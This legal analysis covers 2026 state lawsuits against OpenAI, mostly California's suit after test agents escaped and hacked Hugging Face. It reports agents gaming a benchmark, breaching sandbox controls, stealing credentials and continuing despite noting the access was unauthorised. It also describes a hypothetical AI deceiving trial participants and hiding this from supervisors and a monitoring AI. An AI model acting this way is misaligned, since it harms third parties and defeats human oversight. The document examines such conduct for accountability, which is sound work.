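The wording differs between states, but Florida's tests are typical. The Florida Attorney General's Office sets them out in its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. A business deceives when its statements, omissions or practices would probably mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment, even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone.

A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A company can therefore act unfairly even while telling the truth. Suppose a developer openly calls its chatbot experimental, and the chatbot then coaches depressed teenagers in self-harm. The developer would argue that the chatbot's benefits to millions of other users outweigh the injury. The state would reply that the unfair practice is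 leaving out a safeguard, which benefits hardly anyone. The outcome would depend largely on whether the judge weighs the benefits of the whole chatbot or only those of leaving out the safeguard.

The state can prove deception with an advertisement and evidence of how reasonable people would understand it, without finding a customer who read the advertisement, believed it and suffered as a result. A private plaintiff seeking damages under the same Florida statute has to prove an actual loss. Unfairness does require injury, but the state can prove injury to consumers as a group, with usage data and expert studies. OpenAI's best argument against the Raines, about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, therefore matters much less. The argument matters again if the state asks for damages or refunds, because the court then has to work out who lost what.

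Florida can instead ask for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, and "willful" includes cases where the company should have known better. The total depends on how the court counts violations. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted each of 20,000 children as one violation, the maximum would be $200 million.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

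On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Sam Altman, the chief executive, alleging that he personally chose ChatGPT's features and pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. Four of the ten counts rest on the state's consumer-protection statute. Five use legal theories also found in the families' suits, such as negligence and defective design. The last alleges a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the community shares.

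Florida's main examples of harm are Adam Raine's death and the shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state contrasts these with OpenAI's marketing. The company told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and its advertisements promoted the chatbot for managing health care and running a 2,000-acre farm without mentioning that it makes mistakes. The claim about teenagers is probably the state's best evidence, because it is specific enough to be proved false. OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission is closer to what courts call puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable customer to rely on.

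Florida also uses OpenAI's warnings about human extinction against it. The state argues that a company which believes its technology could end humanity, and releases it anyway, has sold a product whose dangers outweigh its benefits. Consumer cases rarely raise catastrophic risk, but the argument probably adds little here, because that risk has not yet injured anyone in Florida and the complaint turns to suicide and violence in the next paragraph.

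One count in Florida's case against OpenAI uses a standard from the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental consent before a website knowingly collects data from a child under 13. Florida alleges that OpenAI broke this rule and that doing so is an unfair practice under Florida law. The state says expressly that it is not bringing a federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

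The Florida Attorney General's Office asks the court to:

- forbid the practices that violate the consumer-protection and nuisance statutes;
- forbid collecting data from children under 13 unless OpenAI notifies their parents, obtains verifiable consent and lets parents review the data;
- forbid OpenAI to misrepresent ChatGPT's risks or fail to warn of them;
- award penalties, damages (including triple and punitive damages) and legal costs.

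Florida's first request could lead a court to set standards for safety testing, even though the state does not ask for an outside auditor, a test that models must pass before release or a pause in training. Florida's list of unlawful practices includes offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing". Courts generally refuse to order a defendant simply to obey the law, so a judge who granted the request would have to define adequate testing. That would bring a consumer case close to regulating frontier models, on a question where judges have little expertise.

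### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

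The states allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Like the families, they object to its flattery and its imitation of human emotion. Several allegations concern children's data, and Montana adds a claim under its privacy law.

The complaints also discuss AI agents that commit computer crimes, citing OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count on how OpenAI tests agents. OpenAI's response was mainly about child safety. The company pointed to its parental controls and other protections, and said it wanted state policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

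No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer-protection laws (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and California sued in November over the Hugging Face attack. Cases in different states' courts cannot be combined under a single judge, as the families' suits in San Francisco were. OpenAI could win in Kansas and lose in Montana on nearly the same complaint, which gives it a reason to settle with all the states at once.

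Some of the alleged deception concerns frontier safety directly. The states allege that OpenAI made itself look safe by pledging to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and that it did not keep the pledge. Even if that is true, they would need to show that the broken pledge was likely to mislead consumers to their detriment. That is easier to show for a promise to parents than for the research pledge, because someone who uses ChatGPT for homework may never have heard of the pledge.

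A developer can also reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's charitable commitments, calls it a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. Unfairness claims are harder to avoid this way because they don't depend on a promise.

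### What the states won from Meta

The states' settlement with Meta in August 2026 is the best guide to what these suits could produce. Forty-two attorneys general had sued the company in 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four states' claims reached a jury trial in Oakland, California, and that Meta settled less than ten days into the trial. Without admitting wrongdoing, Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general, from states, territories and the District of Columbia, to pay up to $17.1 billion. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) gives the figure as $18 billion.

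Meta also has to change its products. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn off, default blocks at night, muted notifications during school hours and new parental controls. No legislature had to pass these detailed product rules. Their value depends on how long they last, who checks compliance and how well Meta can tell which users are teenagers.

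James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, argues that Meta settled because of the evidence emerging at trial and the prospect of paying a large sum. The $17.1 billion is considerable, but it is only about a month of Meta's revenue at its 2025 rate. The evidence may have mattered as much, since a settlement keeps more of it from being presented in open court.

The Meta case suggests that a settlement with OpenAI would include age checks, stronger parental controls and perhaps limits on flattery. It would probably come slowly, since nearly three years passed between the Meta suits and the settlement. At that pace, Florida's case would end in the spring of 2029. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so an order about how the company tests all its models would last longer than one about a particular model, which would be out of date before a judge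 signed it.

A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. Meta immediately called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, pointing out that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. The problem would be worse for frontier safety, because if one developer had to delay its releases for extra testing, customers could switch to a rival's model the same day.

### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

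Charity law gave two attorneys general a say in how OpenAI governs itself. OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of that subsidiary.

A charity holds its assets for a public purpose, so it cannot simply hand them to investors. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. Either attorney general could have gone to court to try to block OpenAI's recapitalization.

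OpenAI also had a deadline. According to Florida's complaint, half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. A long court fight could have cost OpenAI $20 billion even if it won. After pressure from both states, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. In October 2025 the attorneys general said they would not object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

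The most important conditions concern the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The California Attorney General's Office *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

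OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. A director who released a dangerous model because delay would be expensive would violate the company's charter, whereas a director of an ordinary corporation might have to explain to investors why they delayed a profitable model.

The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its right to appoint directors or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior company staff must also be available to meet his office every quarter. But the agreement does not require OpenAI to report safety incidents, so if its agents escape a test, California may learn about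 it at the next quarterly meeting or from news reports.

The agreement lasts until both sides end it, and the attorney general can ask a San Francisco court to enforce it. But it sets no fines, and the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board can decide to give up.

### Whether OpenAI has kept the conditions

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence came in 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The committee existed before the restructuring, so the delays may not have resulted from the states'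 conditions.

Not For Private Gain reviewed the public record in September 2026:

| Condition | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The safety committee can delay or stop releases | Two formal delays, with no public details of when or why |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The rule is in the company's charter, but OpenAI has not explained what counts as a safety question |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
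| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | OpenAI had not named one, with about a month left |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | First report due soon |

The overlap between the boards seems the most serious weakness. Kolter was the only director who served solely on the nonprofit's board, so nearly everyone responsible for supervising the company also helped run it. California requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties, but training does not provide an independent check on their decisions.

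The Hugging Face attack was the first major test of the arrangement. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server, and the attack followed. Nobody outside the company knows whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warning signs or approved the decision to resume. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the conditions. The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit as a defendant but relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law. Those claims may have been easier to prove than a violation of the charity conditions. To enforce the conditions, the state would have to show what directors considered when they made a decision,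 and the directors could defend almost any decision as serving a mission as broad as benefiting humanity.

### What each power can reach

Suppose a developer skips a test of whether an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen. To sue under consumer law, a state would need to show that the omission made a public statement misleading or substantially injured consumers. It would have little case if the developer had promised nothing and nobody had fallen ill. Under OpenAI's charity conditions, the safety committee could insist on the test before release if it knew the company had skipped it, and directors could not refuse because of the cost.

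Consumer law applies to any developer that sells to the public, while the charity conditions apply only to OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and Meta have never been charities, so no attorney general could have demanded a safety committee as a condition of letting them reorganise. A new developer can avoid charity-law supervision by starting as an ordinary company.

The attorneys general also had the most influence over OpenAI while it needed their consent. They may have another chance to influence it when it sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Under its agreement with California, OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice if the sale would change control of the company or weaken the nonprofit's right to appoint the company's directors. The agreement does not give the state a veto, so the attorney general would have those three weeks to negotiate new terms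 or prepare to ask a court to stop the sale.

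## Lawsuits over AI agents that escaped testing

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack in July, when AI agents that the company was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. No customer or employee had asked for the attack. The state and a small nonprofit that sued earlier are asking San Francisco's Superior Court to apply older laws on hacking, business practices and nuisance to a developer that lost control of its models.

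### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it turned off some safeguards so the test would show the models' full abilities. It relied on an isolated computing environment to keep the models off the internet. On 8 July, agents got past those controls. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in what followed, but a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of it.

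The agents were trying to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it. The break-in did not improve their scores.

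Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no tampering with the public models on its site. The harm was therefore mostly lost confidentiality and the cost of rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and hiring outside investigators. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the attack logs because the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests.

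Press accounts disagree about how long the attack lasted because they measure different things. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the agents inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, and California uses the same figure. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives four and a half days, counting from the first recorded action on 9 July. OpenAI's "under 13 hours" covers only the agents' progress from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Counts of the agents' actions differ less, with Hugging Face first reporting more than 17,000 recorded events and later about 17,600. The figure of roughly 700 in both lawsuits is the number of agents.

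OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same test, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

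### Why federal hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking, and both prosecutors and victims can bring cases under it. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) notes that a person who did what these agents did would have committed a crime. But OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and nothing in the public record suggests that any of them intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

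Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a way around this in a clause about recklessly causing damage. They argue that disabling a model's safeguards, telling it to exploit software and leaving it some outside connection could be reckless. That is a fair description of recklessness, but recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage, and the clause also requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally.

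The precedents they cite have the same limit, since both involve software that the defendant meant to send to other people's machines. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across university and military computers and did far more damage than he expected. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter those computers, whatever he intended it to do there. In a 2021 case, a court let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage. OpenAI, by contrast, had built its test environment to keep the agents in.

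A prosecutor might try to prove willful blindness instead. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 test, a defendant counts as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Letting the test continue on 27 June may have been careless, but staff had looked into the alert first. The prosecutor would need evidence that someone at OpenAI suspected the agents were entering other companies' computers and chose not to find out.

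The agents' notes look like evidence of intent. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and others carried on. If an employee had written that, a court could attribute the employee's state of mind to the company. But American courts treat software as a tool, so they have no settled way to attribute a model's reasoning to its owner.

One civil case suggests that the federal law could work against a company that has been told to keep its agent out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser agent was shopping in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, so Perplexity knew the agent was unwelcome. OpenAI had no such notice from Hugging Face in July. After a second attack, OpenAI would find it harder to claim surprise, but knowing that a test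 is risky is still different from intending a break-in.

Hugging Face has the simplest case. If it could prove intent, it could sue under the federal statute, normally within two years of discovering the damage. It could also sue for negligence, which does not require intent. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts would probably require proof of negligence rather than hold AI makers strictly liable. The May and June warnings would help Hugging Face prove negligence. But it had not sued by the end of September, and it has a commercial reason not to, because its customers include OpenAI and other AI developers.

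### California's hacking law and the autonomy defence

California's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, fits a developer's situation better. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" a computer. A plaintiff can argue that OpenAI caused the access by running the test, even though the agents chose the target. The plaintiff still has to show that OpenAI did so knowingly.

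Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without this rule, OpenAI could have compared its agents to a stranger whose unexpected crime breaks the causal link between a careless act and the injury. A court now has to treat the agents more like a machine the company was running.

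The statute removes only the autonomy defence and does not change what the plaintiff must prove, including knowledge where the claim requires it. OpenAI can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or that someone else was partly at fault. The statute applies only in civil cases, so prosecutors cannot use it.

Its wording creates another difficulty, because it covers AI that has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". That describes Hugging Face well, but other plaintiffs brought both of the suits now in court. A judge would have to decide whether a nonprofit's lost working hours, or a danger to the people of California, count as harm to the plaintiff.

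### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI's company and the nonprofit that controls it on 29 September. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not suing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The hacking statute lets the owner of a computer sue, but LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's servers, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The ban on unlawful practices lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other statutes, so LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 and thereby engaged in an unlawful business practice. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group accuses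 employees or officers of acting with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST also calls it unfair for OpenAI to make everyone else pay for defences against its experiments.

A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. LASST says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision supports this claim. The court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to a policy that threatened the association's mission, though time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count. OpenAI can argue that a group founded to pursue AI safety would have given such briefings anyway.

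LASST is seeking an injunction and legal costs, but not damages. Its main request would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. The word "knowingly" makes this weak protection, because if OpenAI's account is right, the company could have obeyed that order in July and the attack would still have happened. LASST also asks for a ban on unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. That would cover careless testing, but the judge would have to work out which practices to forbid. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

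Much of LASST's account comes from OpenAI's own technical report, so other developers have a reason to publish less after an accident. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. A company could follow that advice and still keep the analysis private until a court demanded it.

### California's complaint and the 80 incidents

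California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appeared to be the first state suit over the incident. Iowa's October complaint had already included a count about how OpenAI tests agents, but Bonta's suit is the first to make the attack its main subject.

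His claims largely avoid the intent problem, because a careless practice can be unfair and a public nuisance does not require intent to harm. The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges deception, because OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Few ChatGPT customers may have heard of these assurances, or of the research pledge in the eight states' claim.

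The state and OpenAI disagree about how the company learned that its agents had escaped. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and an exchange with Hugging Face the next day connected the two investigations. In both accounts, the agents had escaped more than a week before OpenAI responded.

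According to Xinhua, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the state's investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. This is the most important new fact in the complaint. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's phrase "80 known incidents", which could suggest that the public already knew of them all. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and the two totals may use different definitions, but outsiders cannot tell without a description of each incident.

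OpenAI gave the state this number even though no law clearly required it to report every escape. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) shows that the office was already running a formal investigation when it served the subpoena at the end of September. According to the state, OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A lawsuit gives the state more power because a judge can rule on each refusal and order OpenAI to produce the missing incident records. The public may still not see those records if the judge agrees to keep security details confidential.

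OpenAI responded by pointing to its technical report, an independent report it commissioned and its stronger safeguards. It objected that the suit singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). There is evidence that other labs share the problem. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left test environments connected to the internet. But sharing a failing with rivals is not a legal excuse, and OpenAI's argument strengthens the state's claim that such accidents are foreseeable.

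Neither San Francisco case appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI did not have to respond to the state's complaint until mid-December.

### Counting violations

California is asking for civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its nonprofit. As in Florida's case, the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation.

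| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum from both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian misled about safety, supposing there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The smallest total is less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The largest is hypothetical, but California courts have allowed high violation counts in deception cases. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge set a penalty of $1,250 for each misleading communication. A judge setting penalties must also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was willful, and how much the defendant can afford.

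The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits would be hard to find because OpenAI did not sell the research model and made no money from the attack.

### Why the injunction matters more

A $400,000 penalty would not change how a company of OpenAI's size tests its models, and the company would pay it only after the harm. An injunction could change how it runs the next test. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge can make whatever orders are necessary to prevent the unlawful practice. Disobeying an order carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Those penalties are also small for OpenAI, so the pressure would come more from the risk of contempt proceedings and from having to explain each failure to a judge.

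The state can seek an injunction before trial. If a government plaintiff shows that it will probably win under a statute that provides for injunctions, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that an injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

OpenAI's best argument against an injunction may be that it has already fixed the problem, since a court normally grants one only if the misconduct is likely to recur. On 25 July it stopped all work on the research model. It also removed the software through which the agents had escaped and announced stricter isolation and monitoring. The state can reply that OpenAI also thought it had fixed the problem when it restarted the tests on 7 July, and that the agents escaped again the next day.

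On 28 September, as part of the case it brought in June, Florida sought a temporary injunction to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The injunction would affect OpenAI's whole business, so Florida will need stronger evidence of danger than a state that wants only safer test environments.

### Public nuisance from lead paint to AI agents

California's other claim, public nuisance, traditionally protects shared rights from interference such as blocking a road or polluting a river. In California the interference must affect a considerable number of people at the same time, and a court can order the defendant to abate it, meaning to end it or pay for its removal.

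Ten California cities and counties have already won a large nuisance case over a product, lead paint. In 2017 an appeals court held three manufacturers liable because their businesses had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The court limited the clean-up to houses built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, after 19 years of litigation.

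Courts have reached different results in opioid nuisance cases. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson in 2019, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021. The court held that nuisance law did not cover marketing and selling a lawful product, and that the company did not control its pills after selling them. That same month, a California trial judge ruled for four opioid makers because the local governments had not proved that false marketing led to inappropriate prescriptions. The following year, a federal judge in San Francisco found the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for a public nuisance because it filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks.

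California's case against OpenAI is stronger on control than any of these. OpenAI's agents were running on its own computers, under its own instructions, and it could have switched them off. The state also isn't attacking the sale of a lawful product. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's June complaint is weaker on this point because he calls ChatGPT itself a nuisance, and a judge could compare it to the pills in the Oklahoma case.

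The shared right is harder to identify. Hugging Face is a private company, and it would normally be the one to sue over an intrusion into its servers. Bonta's office says that everyone who relies on a connected computer must now bear the cost of protection against OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". That describes a risk to the public more than an interference with a right they share. Courts sometimes act on risk alone, and they have long treated gunpowder stored near houses as a public nuisance before any explosion. To rely on that comparison, the state would need to show that OpenAI's tests still endanger many people. The 80 incidents could prove this if enough of them reached computers outside OpenAI.

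The judge would also weigh the danger of the conduct against its usefulness. OpenAI can reasonably say that it tests hacking ability to decide which safeguards a model needs, and that a ban on such tests would make its products more dangerous. The state can accept this and still object to how OpenAI ran the tests, because a test is no more useful when the agents can escape.

### Whether a judge could supervise AI testing

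Judges have supervised technical companies before. The 2002 judgment that settled the United States' antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code and staff. They checked Microsoft's compliance until 2011, at the company's expense. A San Francisco judge could adopt a similar arrangement for OpenAI, though its experts would need to work faster and be trusted with models that other companies and governments would like to steal.

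The order would have to be specific enough for OpenAI to know when it was in breach. A judge is badly placed to decide how capable a model may become before testing it is too dangerous, but can much more easily decide whether the company stopped a test after an alarm. Suppose the order had required OpenAI to halt any hacking test as soon as its security tools flagged activity outside the test, and to restart only after a review by someone outside the research team. The alert on 27 June would have triggered that rule 11 days before the agents began the escape that ended at Hugging Face. False alarms would delay some research, but a judge can understand those delays and adjust the rule.

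Under California procedure, an order to do something new, such as install monitoring or pay for outside experts, would normally be suspended while OpenAI appealed, but an order to refrain from something would normally stay in force. A ban on testing hacking agents on any machine with a route to the internet would therefore protect the state sooner than a detailed programme of safety improvements, even if the programme would do more good.

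## What damages can deter when a catastrophe would exceed a company's wealth

Damages can influence companies that nobody has sued, while an injunction changes what one company does after it loses in court. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but that reason weakens when the harm would cost more than the developer owns, as the worst harms from frontier AI would.

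### The judgment-proof problem

A firm that cares only about money takes a precaution if it costs less than the damages the firm expects to avoid. The Hand formula, B < P × L, is the same test applied to society as a whole, with B as the burden of the precaution and P × L as the expected loss. If courts always award the full loss, the firm will choose the precautions that society would want, without any official having to work out which ones those are.

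In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability is a better fit for AI than a tax on risk. A carbon tax works because economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, even though nobody can trace a flood to a particular power station. With AI, nobody can say in advance how much risk a training run adds, but victims can often trace an accident to a particular model and the company behind it.

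Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer is worth $100 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $500 million to society and $50 million to the developer. If the precaution costs $200 million, the developer will not take it, even if it knows it would lose every lawsuit after a disaster.

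Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. The threat of damages does not fully deter such a company. The usual example is an uninsured driver with no savings, but a very rich company is in the same position if the harm is large enough. A developer worth $1 trillion could not cover the loss from a pandemic that cost $10 trillion. Victims could not collect even the full $1 trillion, because much of the developer's market value reflects future profits that investors would stop expecting after a catastrophe.

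*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) for the research organisation RAND, finds that existing law already exposes careless developers to enough liability to bankrupt them. But it lists developers' limited assets among tort law's inherent weaknesses. Another weakness is that some developers may discount a serious risk because of their own unusual views, and the threat of damages does little to deter a company that doesn't believe the accident will happen.

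### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making the developer pay before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes an accident that the developer can afford, and the accident suggests that something far worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, meaning money beyond what compensates the victim.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

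That calculation gives the right incentive only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. The less likely a company is to have to pay an award, the larger the award must be to have the same effect. The $100 billion firm already stands to lose the first $100 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The remaining $900 billion, which nobody could collect, is an expected loss of $900 million a year. If an accident of the same kind whose damages the firm could pay has a 2% chance each year, the award after it must be $900 million ÷ 0.02, or $45 billion.

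Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for the punitive award S to one plaintiff:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- N is the expected harm that would be too large to collect.
- C_P is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- C_T is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause.
- E_P measures how closely the catastrophic risk moves with the plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, E_P is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
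- E_A is the average of that measure across all the payable harms.

Weil describes C_T inconsistently, which makes a large difference to the award. Suppose the only kind of payable accident that could happen would cause $500 million of harm to one plaintiff. If C_T means the harm expected beforehand, it is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million, and the formula gives the $45 billion award. But Weil also describes estimating C_T from the harm the system has actually done. C_T is then $500 million, the award is $900 million, and the firm expects to pay only $18 million a year for a $900 million risk.

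Under the first meaning, the incentives work well. A precaution that halves the chance of both the accident and the catastrophe saves the firm $500 million a year, which equals the precaution's value to society. If a precaution halves only the chance of the accident, the award doubles to $90 billion and the firm saves nothing in punitive damages. This matters because a company may find it easier to prevent embarrassing small failures than to remove the underlying danger.

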